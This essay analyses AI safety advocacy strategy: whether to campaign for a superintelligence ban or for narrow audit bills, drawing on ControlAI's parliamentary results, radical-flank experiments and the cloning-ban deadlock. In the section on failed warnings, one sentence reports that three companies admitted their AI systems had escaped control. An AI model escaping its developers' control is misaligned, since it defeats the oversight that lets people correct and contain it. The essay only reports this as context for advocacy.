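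The same post describes a disagreement over SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians found the actual bill suspicious because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. The bill would have required much more than annual reports. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from competition. Neither was responding to a warning about extinction. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded instead that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form.

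Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a year later, which supports the friend's view, at least about what could pass. But Soares recalls thinking at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass and would improve the public debate, though he allows that hindsight may have affected his memory. If he remembers correctly, the two mainly disagree about whether losing with a more honest bill would have been worth more than a better chance of passing a weak law.

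### Objections from his readers

One reader of Soares's post asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger. The companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have switched. The reader also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had improved, so advocates should not credit their own bluntness. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. He also suspects that people who kept making the arguments bluntly in the following years caused part of the change.

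Another reader of Soares's post had contributed to a report written mostly in 2023 and had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". He commented that an advocate who pushed too far at that time did more harm than good, but that this was no longer true in 2025. By September 2026 the president was talking about superintelligence at the United Nations. Using the word can no longer do much harm to an advocate's credibility, though asking for a ban on superintelligence still may.

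Other readers were more concerned with how advocates speak. One warned that listeners may feel taken for idiots if a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious. Some wanted to go further than Soares and publicly call employees of AI companies evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares says his advice is about what people say and is compatible with politeness.

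*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives three reasons why messages about extinction put the public off: people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with information that has no connection to their own lives. These reasons may apply less to legislators, who think about wars and pandemics as part of their job.

Milder messages can also fail to attract people. A former PauseAI staff member wrote under Soares's post that he had once hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them to worry about extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and nobody took it up. He now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. This was one attempt with one audience, but it suggests that a more familiar worry does not guarantee that people will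 listen.

### Asking for less than you believe necessary

An advocate may damage trust in a different way if she thinks only a halt can prevent extinction but talks to a senator only about incident reports. Soares argues that this uses up credibility she will need later. If she returns the next year to say that everyone is likely to die, the senator will wonder why she did not mention it before. Opponents can also find out what she believes, since many people in this field have published their views for years. One contributor to an online debate about tactics even recommended sending respectable staff to Washington to make small requests that would secretly sabotage AI development, and an industry lobbyist could quote this to discredit advocates who ask for narrower laws.

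She can remedy this without campaigning for a ban. Soares suggests telling the senator one's honest view of the danger, offering to explain it whenever he is interested, and meanwhile working with him where interests overlap. She could say in one sentence that she would vote to prohibit superintelligence, then spend the rest of the half-hour on whistleblower protection. The argument from trust is an argument against concealing one's views, so a group that works only on narrow bills can satisfy it.

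Honesty does not always lead people to demand a ban. A reader who put the danger nearer 25% than 90% told Soares that he could not honestly say AI development should stop, because a badly designed stop could make matters worse. He compared such a call to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders they prefer to continue with safeguards, without adding that they would stop if they knew a good way to do it. The first reader agreed that he had sometimes made this mistake.

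### What lawmakers have agreed to sign

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, thinks the whole discussion of respectability wrongly assumes that policymakers have already rejected warnings about superintelligence and extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most have never heard of either. He says advocates must get policymakers' attention and inform them before trying to persuade them and asking them to act. Before ControlAI began, he writes, experts warned that politicians could not be talked to about extinction and that raising it might do harm. He says the campaign's results in Britain prove those experts wrong.

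Those results are the largest body of evidence on this question. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, published an assessment of them in 2026; one member writes as lgonza. ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three full-time staff for this work. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign.

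The paper declares a conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI supplied the figures and commented on the draft. The 48.5% also leaves out everyone who ignored the emails or declined a meeting, and people who agree to hear about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

ControlAI's campaign has been ranked at or near the top of nine campaigns for speed of recruitment. Another of the nine, the climate campaign Zero Hour, won over 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. That is around 45 parliamentarians a year, against about 94 for ControlAI. However, ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and its Westminster supporters are almost equally split between the two houses, so it had perhaps 46 MPs. Counting MPs alone, both campaigns recruited about 35 a year. The People's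 Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 MPs in about twelve months. The comparison makes ControlAI's record look better than it is, though the record is still impressive for a few people campaigning on an unfamiliar subject.

The British signatories did not call for a ban. Their statement notes that scientists and company leaders have called for action on the risk of extinction, and it describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. It urges Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a Labour MP could sign it without asking for more than the government had already said it would do.

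ControlAI has used stronger wording elsewhere. The Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* says that Canada should negotiate an international regime, with verification, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The German version makes the same request.

| Country | What signatories ask for | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 |
| Canada | A negotiated international prohibition | 13 named, one of them on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs |
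| Germany | A negotiated international prohibition | 1 |

The Canadian list includes Liberals, Conservatives and independent senators, so demanding a prohibition does not confine ControlAI to the political fringe. lgonza and colleagues say that one staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. Thirteen named supporters from 100 meetings is far below the British rate, which may be because a prohibition is harder to sign. But the Canadian campaign for a prohibition is newer, some of the meetings may have preceded it, and one of the thirteen signed for a whole party. The signatories are asking their government to negotiate abroad, which does not commit them to sending a Canadian executive to prison, as the Sanders-Casar bill might do to an American one.

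The German page also names the wrong country. It tells readers that protecting Germans must be a priority and then says that "Canada should negotiate" the regime. A German legislative aide who noticed this might doubt ControlAI's competence more than its ideas, and policymakers asked about bad meetings made the same sort of complaint.

The British figures therefore support Alfour by showing that a group can talk frankly about extinction to backbenchers of several parties and keep their goodwill. They leave open whether it would get the same response if it asked for a ban. ControlAI asked for less in Britain than it thinks necessary, since its stated aim is national laws and international agreements to prevent superintelligence (ControlAI, 2026). Because it publishes that aim, its approach is close to what Soares recommends to advocates in Washington, which is to give a frank warning and then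 make a request that the listener can grant.

A reader of Alfour's post was not very impressed by the two House of Lords debates on superintelligence that followed. Signatures and debates require little of a politician, and they don't show how ministers regard ControlAI. lgonza and coauthors found that British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes policymakers as first becoming aware of the problem, then convinced, then active, and finally champions. ControlAI has made many backbenchers aware of the problem and convinced some of them, but it has so far been less successful at turning signatories into sponsors of legislation.

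### Warnings that seem not to come true

A campaigner who gains attention by predicting a catastrophe may lose it if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) compares the fear of superintelligence with earlier fears of overpopulation and nuclear power. He observes that the leading thinkers in such movements usually avoid giving dates, while many of their followers expect the event soon. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on the collapse of industrial society, presented its models as illustrations, but readers took them as forecasts.

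Legislators are likely to remember the followers' version. The official at Soares's dinner thought the worst could begin within three years, so by the end of 2027 he will either have seen signs of it or have reason to feel misled. Supporters of a pause could also lose credibility if it prevented a catastrophe, because they would have no evidence that it had. Programmers spent years repairing computers before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been exaggerated.

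A demand for a ban depends more on the forecast than a demand for incident reports does. If AI had caused only minor accidents by 2030, a senator who voted in 2026 to close an industry might look foolish, but one who voted for reporting rules would not, because the reports would have recorded those accidents. Campaigners can limit the damage to their credibility by explaining that they do not know when superintelligence will arrive and by predicting smaller events that would come first. Some of these events have now happened. Sanders's office could cite admissions by three companies that their systems had escaped control, which nobody could have done when the first calls for a pause appeared in 2023.

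Repeated warnings may also wear an audience out even if no prediction fails. A newcomer who replied to Soares said that constant dire warnings leave some people depressed and others dismissive, because they feel unable to change anything. He wanted campaigners to publicise their victories as well. This is easier for those who work on narrow bills because they have had some victories to publicise.

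### Whether warnings attract builders

Landau-Taylor's main charge is that warnings about superintelligence helped to bring it closer, which some of ControlAI's readers also argued. He writes that Peter Thiel met a founder of DeepMind at an event run by the organisation now called MIRI, and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked the head of MIRI and another leader of the movement whether publicity might speed up the research they feared. He says both called this entirely plausible but seemed uninterested in the question.

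He expects the same from governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide the future of humanity, he argues, the government will take over AI research for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. The United States did build biological weapons, which partly supports his argument, but President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and the country then joined a treaty banning them.

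The movement's early members worried about this themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says they tried to work as quietly as possible, partly because public attention might set off a race. It is hard to know how much their warnings mattered. Thiel's money and introductions probably helped DeepMind, but its founders already wanted to build general intelligence, and Google's researchers had commercial reasons for inventing much of the technology behind today's chatbots.

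The charge also applies to both demands. Telling a senator that superintelligence would be immensely powerful might give him the idea of building it, whatever law the campaigner then requests. A ban campaigner at least has to argue that nobody could control it, which makes it less attractive as a weapon. A campaigner who wants safety tests so that America can stay ahead may encourage the race more. Further warnings can probably do less harm in Washington now than when Landau-Taylor was writing, in January 2025, because the president already wants to win the race.

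### A moderate group keeps its distance

In September 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI repeated the warning made by the sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence, but did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors and, according to Roll Call, said that the Alliance supports lawmakers who confront the risks "head-on".

Steinhauser gave no detailed reason for declining to endorse Bernie Sanders's bill, but one is easy to guess. He is a Republican strategist who had published his appeal to Trump and Xi in the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, and Republicans who listen to him might listen less if he endorsed a bill by Sanders. By declining, he could present himself as the reasonable alternative, so the bill may even have helped him.

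That works only if legislators can tell the groups apart. Landau-Taylor, who has moved in the same circles for years, lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates testing standards, alongside PauseAI, which advocates a global halt, as lobbyists for a single "AI Doomer" coalition. A congressional aide with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting could easily do the same.

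## How a demand for a ban affects the fate of moderate bills

A legislator who mistakes the Alliance for Secure AI for PauseAI might vote against an audit bill because he dislikes bans. One who knows the difference might like the audit bill better because it asks for so much less. Campaigners make confident claims in both directions, usually with one of four effects in mind:

- Contrast: a narrow bill looks mild beside a ban, so more people accept it.
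- Bargaining: campaigners ask for a ban and settle for a narrow bill they could not have won by asking for it directly.
- Contamination: people who dislike the ban come to dislike every AI safety bill.
- Splitting: supporters of the ban and supporters of the narrow bill vote against each other, and neither bill passes.

These effects could matter more than the ban's own chance of passing. In the invented example used earlier, a ban campaign that lowered the narrow bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points had to raise the ban's chance by 0.3 points to match the narrow campaign. If it raised the narrow bill's chance by 5 points, it would need to add only 0.1 points to the ban's. If it raised the narrow bill's chance by 10 points, it would match the narrow campaign even with no chance of winning a ban.

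### Whether a ban makes an audit bill look mild

Researchers call the more extreme part of a social movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the most useful experiments on the subject, because they varied a radical group's demands separately from its tactics. In the larger experiment, 1,656 Americans read about a climate group and then about a moderate group that lobbied, circulated petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the first group's demands and tactics varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

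The moderate group got more support when the first group was violent, averaging 73.2 out of 100 compared with 69.3 when the first group was peaceful. The difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation, and an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people found an effect of the same relative size. In both studies, people who had read about the more extreme tactics saw the moderate group's methods as less radical and identified with the group more.

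Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This result is more relevant to a campaign like ControlAI's, which sends emails and holds meetings and is radical only in what it asks for. The closest comparison in the climate experiment is between the two peaceful versions of the first group. The moderate group scored 70.2 beside the one-year demand and 68.4 beside the 15-year one. The gap in the animal rights experiment was in the same direction, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

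The radical demand in the study may also have been too mild to show an effect. Participants rated the one-year demand 66 out of 100 for radicalness and the 15-year demand 40. The gap between violent tactics, at 72, and peaceful ones, at 26, was much wider. A demand to dissolve AI companies arguably differs more from a demand for incident reporting than the study's two demands differed from each other.

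Other experiments have varied policies instead of groups, which is closer to adding a ban to a debate. In six survey experiments on American politics, people who saw an extreme policy judged a mainstream policy on the same side to be more centrist, and this increased support for the mainstream one. Their own views on the issue showed no sign of changing. This suggests that proposing a ban could win some support for an audit bill without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous. But the effect may be weaker for AI because voters have not yet sorted AI policies into left and right as they have with taxes or guns.

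A real protest campaign gave a more mixed result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and anyone following the news closely would have heard more about both groups.

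Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil had no such link with support for climate policies; if anything, the link was slightly negative. People who already felt little sympathy for Friends of the Earth seemed to turn further against the policies, while sympathisers became keener. For a campaigner who hopes that demanding a ban will make an audit bill more popular, this result matters more than the gain for Friends of the Earth, because the bill is a policy.

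A proposed ban can make an audit bill look mild only if voters see the ban as extreme, and it is not clear that they do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters, which asked about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which is close to what the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for.

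One reader of the online essay *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* suggested that PauseAI could widen the range of acceptable policies for people who want strict regulation, by demanding more than they do. Another replied that an indefinite pause already seemed a moderate, centrist position, given how worried the public is. If the second reader is right about voters, a campaign for a ban would have to help moderate bills by making them look reasonable to legislators, many of whom probably find a ban extreme.

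The survey does not test for a contrast effect, because everyone answered the same questions. The institute also described the standards attractively, as guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, while it described the option of no regulation as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to show a demand to ban superintelligence to half the participants and then ask everyone about an audit law. It would be cheap, since about 1,000 people in each half would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference in support.

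### Whether a ban discredits every safety bill

The strongest evidence that extreme activism can reduce support for a movement's policies comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. It compared a control group with participants who learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reduction was larger for more extreme protests. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase.

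Other researchers have found that radical protests turn people against the activists without reducing support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint alienated participants from the protesters but did not reduce support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, of the Freie Universität Berlin, likewise found in a survey experiment that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

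In six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people identified less with each cause after reading about extreme protests, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Two of them were later among the three researchers who found that a violent group helped a moderate one. The findings are compatible, because a violent group can make people like its cause less and still make a peaceful group look better by comparison.

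How people encounter the two groups probably explains some of the disagreement. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes people more likely to contrast them. If more time passes, people may carry their dislike of one group over to the other. Testori points out in *Do Words Matter?* (2026) that people often see a single report about one protest, with no moderate group for comparison. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests over university catering in Britain (485 participants) and over fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals.

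Most of this research concerns people who block roads or break things, and few campaigners for a superintelligence ban do either. One exception is Stop AI, a small American group whose members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The research gives some reason to worry that Stop AI could hurt an audit bill's chances, but much less reason to worry that an MP could do so by introducing a ban in Parliament.

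A radical demand makes a group less popular. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all human use of animals scored 2.5 out of 7 for support, while one that wanted better conditions on farms scored 4.5. But reading about the radical group did not lower participants' support for the moderate group they read about next. This suggests that people who reject a ban can still be open to audits, at least when nobody has told them that the two are parts of one plan.

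In politics, someone will usually tell the public that the moderates and the radicals are really one group. An investor who wants to stop the RAISE Act has an incentive to say that its supporters really want to shut down AI research, and he can cite the lists of "doomer" lobbyists that critics already draw up to link the two. Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents who persuade the public of such a link could shrink the benefit to the moderates, or even reverse it, but they did not test this.

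None of these researchers measured legislators' votes. A legislator on a committee considering both a ban and an audit bill will compare them directly, which favours contrast. But she also hears from lobbyists paid to connect the two, and she knows that voting for the milder bill may encourage its supporters to ask for more. The gain of four points out of 100 in the climate experiment measures how people felt about a group, not a bill's chance of passing.

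### Asking for a ban and settling for less

Psychologists call one version of this tactic the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked American students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. None agreed. The researchers then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half said yes, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. Researchers in Germany repeated the experiment more than forty years later and again found that people were more likely to agree to the small request after refusing the large one.

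The average effect is smaller than in the original experiment. Other researchers pooled 35 years of studies and found a small increase in the number of people who agreed to the second request, but no reliable increase in the number who then did what they had promised. The technique might help a campaigner collect signatures from legislators, but it is less likely to get them to turn up and vote.

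The same person also has to make both requests. Fewer students agreed to the zoo trip when a different person had first asked them for two years of counselling than when they heard only the zoo request. The usual explanation is that people return a concession, and a new person making a smaller request hasn't conceded anything. If that applies in Congress, ControlAI could win support for audits by asking for a ban first, but a separate group asking for audits the next day would get no help from ControlAI's meeting. Contrast, however, depends on legislators seeing two separate groups.

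Legislators also compromise when they dislike what will happen if they refuse. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy law to a public vote. He offered to withdraw the proposal if the legislature passed a somewhat weaker law by the end of June. The legislature passed one unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the last day that Mactaggart could withdraw his proposal. Technology companies disliked the new law, but it was easier to amend than one the voters had approved.

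Sanders and Casar's bill cannot pass over Trump's veto, so a company gains nothing by agreeing to audits in exchange for the bill's withdrawal. If companies came to believe that a later Congress and president might pass it, they would have a reason to help write a narrow law first.

The AI Policy Institute survey suggests that offering safety rules could considerably weaken support for a ban. Asked to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. Support for the same ban fell by a third, to 38%, when the alternative was data centres with safety rules, worker retraining and other protections. Such an offer would please campaigners for narrow bills but set back those who believe that only a ban prevents extinction.

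The state laws are weak evidence that starting with a larger demand produces a stronger law. New York's sponsors first asked for far more than California's did with SB 53, but the two laws ended up similar. New York's larger demand won at most a shorter reporting deadline and an office to oversee developers. California's first demand wasn't really small either, since everyone involved remembered SB 1047.

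### How two cloning bans blocked each other

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, almost nobody in Congress defended cloning a human baby, and a ban looked easy to pass. But members disagreed about whether to allow scientists to clone human embryos for medical research without implanting them in a womb. Representatives Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed banning both kinds of cloning, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, wanted to ban only the use of cloned embryos to start a pregnancy.

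| Date | Body | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | US House | Replace the full ban with the narrower one | Failed, 178 to 249 |
| July 2001 | US House | Full ban | Passed, 265 to 162 |
| February 2003 | US House | Replace the full ban with the narrower one | Failed, 174 to 231 |
| February 2003 | US House | Full ban | Passed, 241 to 155 |
| November 2003 | UN legal committee | Postpone work on a treaty for two years | Passed, 80 to 79 |
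| March 2005 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding declaration against human cloning | Passed, 84 to 34 |

The full ban had a majority in the House and the support of President George W. Bush. In the Senate, Sam Brownback of Kansas and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana sponsored it, while Dianne Feinstein of California, Orrin Hatch of Utah and others sponsored the narrower ban. Both bills had support from both parties, but neither had the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the Senate passed neither. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced that it had cloned a baby, a claim nobody ever verified. Even this did not bring the two sides together, and by the end of 2005 Congress had not banned any form of human cloning.

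In the US debate over human cloning, each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Supporters of a full ban argued that the narrower ban would let scientists create cloned human embryos and then require that they be destroyed, which these supporters regarded as killing. Supporters of research thought it monstrous to jail a scientist for looking for a cure for diabetes. In 2007 the House voted on a bill that would have banned only the use of cloning to start a pregnancy. The bill needed a two-thirds majority and failed 204 to 213, and many of its opponents wanted a full ban.

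The United Nations split in the same way. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries insisted that it cover cloning for research too. Countries that wanted to avoid a showdown won a postponement by one vote, and the General Assembly later shortened the delay to a year. It then abandoned the treaty and passed a non-binding declaration. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research.

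Britain had passed a narrow ban in 2001. A court ruled that November that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, ministers introduced a bill to ban implanting them, and Parliament passed it in under three weeks. Some members of Parliament wanted to ban research as well, but could not block a bill the government supported. In the United States, the Senate's 60-vote rule let each side block the other. The Food and Drug Administration had also claimed authority over human cloning in 1998, so members of Congress may have felt that holding out carried little risk.

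### Whether AI bills compete in the same way

Two bills on one subject can both pass. In 1996 governments tightened an existing treaty's restrictions on landmines. Campaigners for a complete ban called the result hopelessly inadequate, though few of them would have preferred no restrictions at all. The next year 122 countries signed a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. China and the United States stayed out of the ban but joined the tighter restrictions.

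Most supporters of a superintelligence ban take a similar view of audits, and Ansari has called for both a ban and regulation. ControlAI refuses to support some weaker measures, but that is different from asking legislators to vote against them. Suppose that 35 senators want a ban, 35 want only audits, and 30 want neither. If all the ban's supporters also vote for audits, the audit bill gets 70 votes. If 11 of them refuse, it gets 59, one short of the 60 needed to end debate. A small group of holdouts could therefore block the bill, but there is little sign of such a group at present.

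Campaigners for a ban could still have a reason to withhold support from a narrow bill. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws, so a campaigner who hopes that California will one day restrict superintelligence might reasonably prefer no federal law to that draft. Trahan's new version mostly removes this objection.

Licensing is more likely than auditing to cause the kind of split seen over cloning. Under a licensing law, a regulator could approve a superintelligence once its developer had shown that it was safe. That would give supporters of a conditional prohibition, which the *Statement* proposes, most of what they asked for. But supporters of the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill could see the law as official permission to build the thing they fear, much as opponents of embryo research saw the narrower cloning bill. Campaigners who have spent years calling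 for a "ban" together might discover only then that they disagree about what it should mean.

Supporters of narrow bills can also refuse to vote for the ban, and most probably would, but that would hurt the ban without affecting an AI audit bill. In the cloning dispute, each side blocked the other's bill because both wanted to outlaw the same act but disagreed about whether to outlaw a second one. An AI audit bill and a superintelligence ban regulate mostly different things, so Congress could pass both, or pass the audit bill first and continue debating the ban for years.

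### Dividing the work between groups

If a demand for a ban can make moderate bills look more reasonable by contrast without discrediting them by association, some groups could press for a ban while others negotiate the wording of narrow bills. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab recommends this kind of variety to people who work on AI safety. She says parts of the climate movement try to change how the public thinks, for example by making "climate emergency" a common phrase, while other groups push for specific changes.

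In 1917, Alice Paul's National Woman's Party picketed the White House for women's suffrage, and the police arrested many of its members. Carrie Chapman Catt's much larger National American Woman Suffrage Association condemned the pickets and lobbied President Wilson politely. He endorsed the suffrage amendment in January 1918, and historians still argue about how much credit each group deserves. Although their methods differed, both groups wanted the same amendment, so a legislator could satisfy them with one vote. ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly use the same methods but want different laws, so no single vote is likely to satisfy both.

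Radicals can also help moderates raise money. Social Change Lab cites a 1984 study by the sociologist Herbert Haines, who found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP in the 1960s as more radical ones gained attention. A company alarmed by the Sanders-Casar bill might likewise start funding groups that want audits. Critics, possibly including the groups that want a ban, would then say that the industry had bought its own regulators.

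Radical and moderate groups can divide the work only if legislators can tell them apart. Each group needs its own name, spokespeople and reputation, and preferably its own donors. The Future of Life Institute, which has backed both a ban and narrower laws, is poorly placed to play both roles itself, though it can fund others to play them. Simpson and colleagues think a moderate group may gain more if it openly distances itself from the radicals, whereas Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises radical and moderate groups to stress the messages they share. The groups can do both if they publicly agree about the danger and disagree about the law. Steinhauser took roughly this approach in responding to the Sanders-Casar bill.

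Groups that distance themselves from each other can easily end up attacking each other. An audit group may be tempted to call the ban ridiculous to please a sceptical senator, who will then quote the remark when the group next warns him about superintelligence. A ban group may tell its members that anyone who accepts audits has sold out. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts people who work on AI safety into one camp that tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies and another that tends to want binding standards like those for medicines. Someone who has spent years lobbying for a compulsory audit law without endorsing a ban may feel that neither description fits and resent having to choose.

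Some people reject the division of labour because they do not want a popular campaign at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht describes a growing belief that advocates must make AI safety a prominent public issue and organise voters to pressure policymakers, and he argues against building such a movement. If he is right, even a well-run division of labour would be a mistake, because the public campaign would do harm.

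No one coordinates the groups' demands, so a group that finds it easier to raise money for a ban will campaign for one even if the movement already has enough ban campaigners. An agreement between the main organisations could prevent the worst conflicts. Groups campaigning for audits could promise not to testify against a ban, and ban groups could promise not to urge legislators to reject an audit bill. They would need to agree on exceptions beforehand. For example, a ban group would find it hard to stay silent about a federal audit bill that also cancelled every state AI law, and an audit group that learned of its opposition only on the morning of the vote would probably not trust it again.

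## Who joins each coalition, and who leaves

The demand a group chooses also affects who will campaign alongside it. An evangelical pastor and a union organiser can both sign a statement that nobody should build superintelligence yet, because it leaves open who would enforce the rule and pay for it. Neither has much reason to attend a rally for an audit bill. But an AI company can accept an audit bill, and a senator can vote for one without having to justify closing an industry to the voters in her state.

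Campaigners need broad public support, which makes an issue harder for politicians to ignore. They also need allies among companies and committee members, who can keep a particular bill moving or quietly block it. Both coalitions can lose members as a text changes. For example, a ban may lose signatories once its penalties are written down, and companies may stop supporting an audit bill that gains a power to block releases.

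### Pastors, unions and Steve Bannon

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* drew an unusual mix of signatories. Roussel and colleagues note that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, also signed, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

The Future of Life Institute then tried to build a movement from people like these. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), church leaders sat next to union representatives, and people who had drafted Sanders to run for president met commentators from Trump's MAGA movement.

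The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) presents it as the work of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. It has 908 individual signatories and the backing of 313 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The published list repeats several names and includes a travel website, so the total is a poor guide to the coalition's strength. A few large members, such as the teachers' union, probably matter more than the other 300.

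Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The audience included clergy of several denominations, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bannon told them, "We're not doomers," but he did not want to let the companies do whatever they liked. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

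Some laboratory employees have gone further and endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill itself, including two named by the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

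These endorsements help answer the criticism, noted by Axios, that talk of doom is another form of hype for the AI industry. That criticism is hard to apply to an employee who supports a bill that would stop his company's main project and could bar him from the industry for ten years if he violated it. But these few employees cannot speak for their companies, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has endorsed the ban.

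### From a sentence to a statute

Only one of the *Declaration*'s 33 principles is a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, in nearly the same words as the 2025 *Statement*. The others cover subjects such as chatbots that exploit children, AI monopolies and companies' legal liability. A parent who signed because of the chatbots may have no firm view on superintelligence.

Some endorsers made their reservations public. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supports the "spirit" of the principles. In its accompanying statement, it asks for collective bargaining, copyright protection and worker training, but does not mention superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed but warned that the liability and competition provisions would need more work before they became policy.

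Another signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, announced in November 2025 that he would lead a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". This work is consistent with signing the *Declaration* if he expects scientists to agree one day that such a system is safe, because the prohibition would then end. He would have difficulty supporting the Sanders-Casar bill, because its ban would be permanent.

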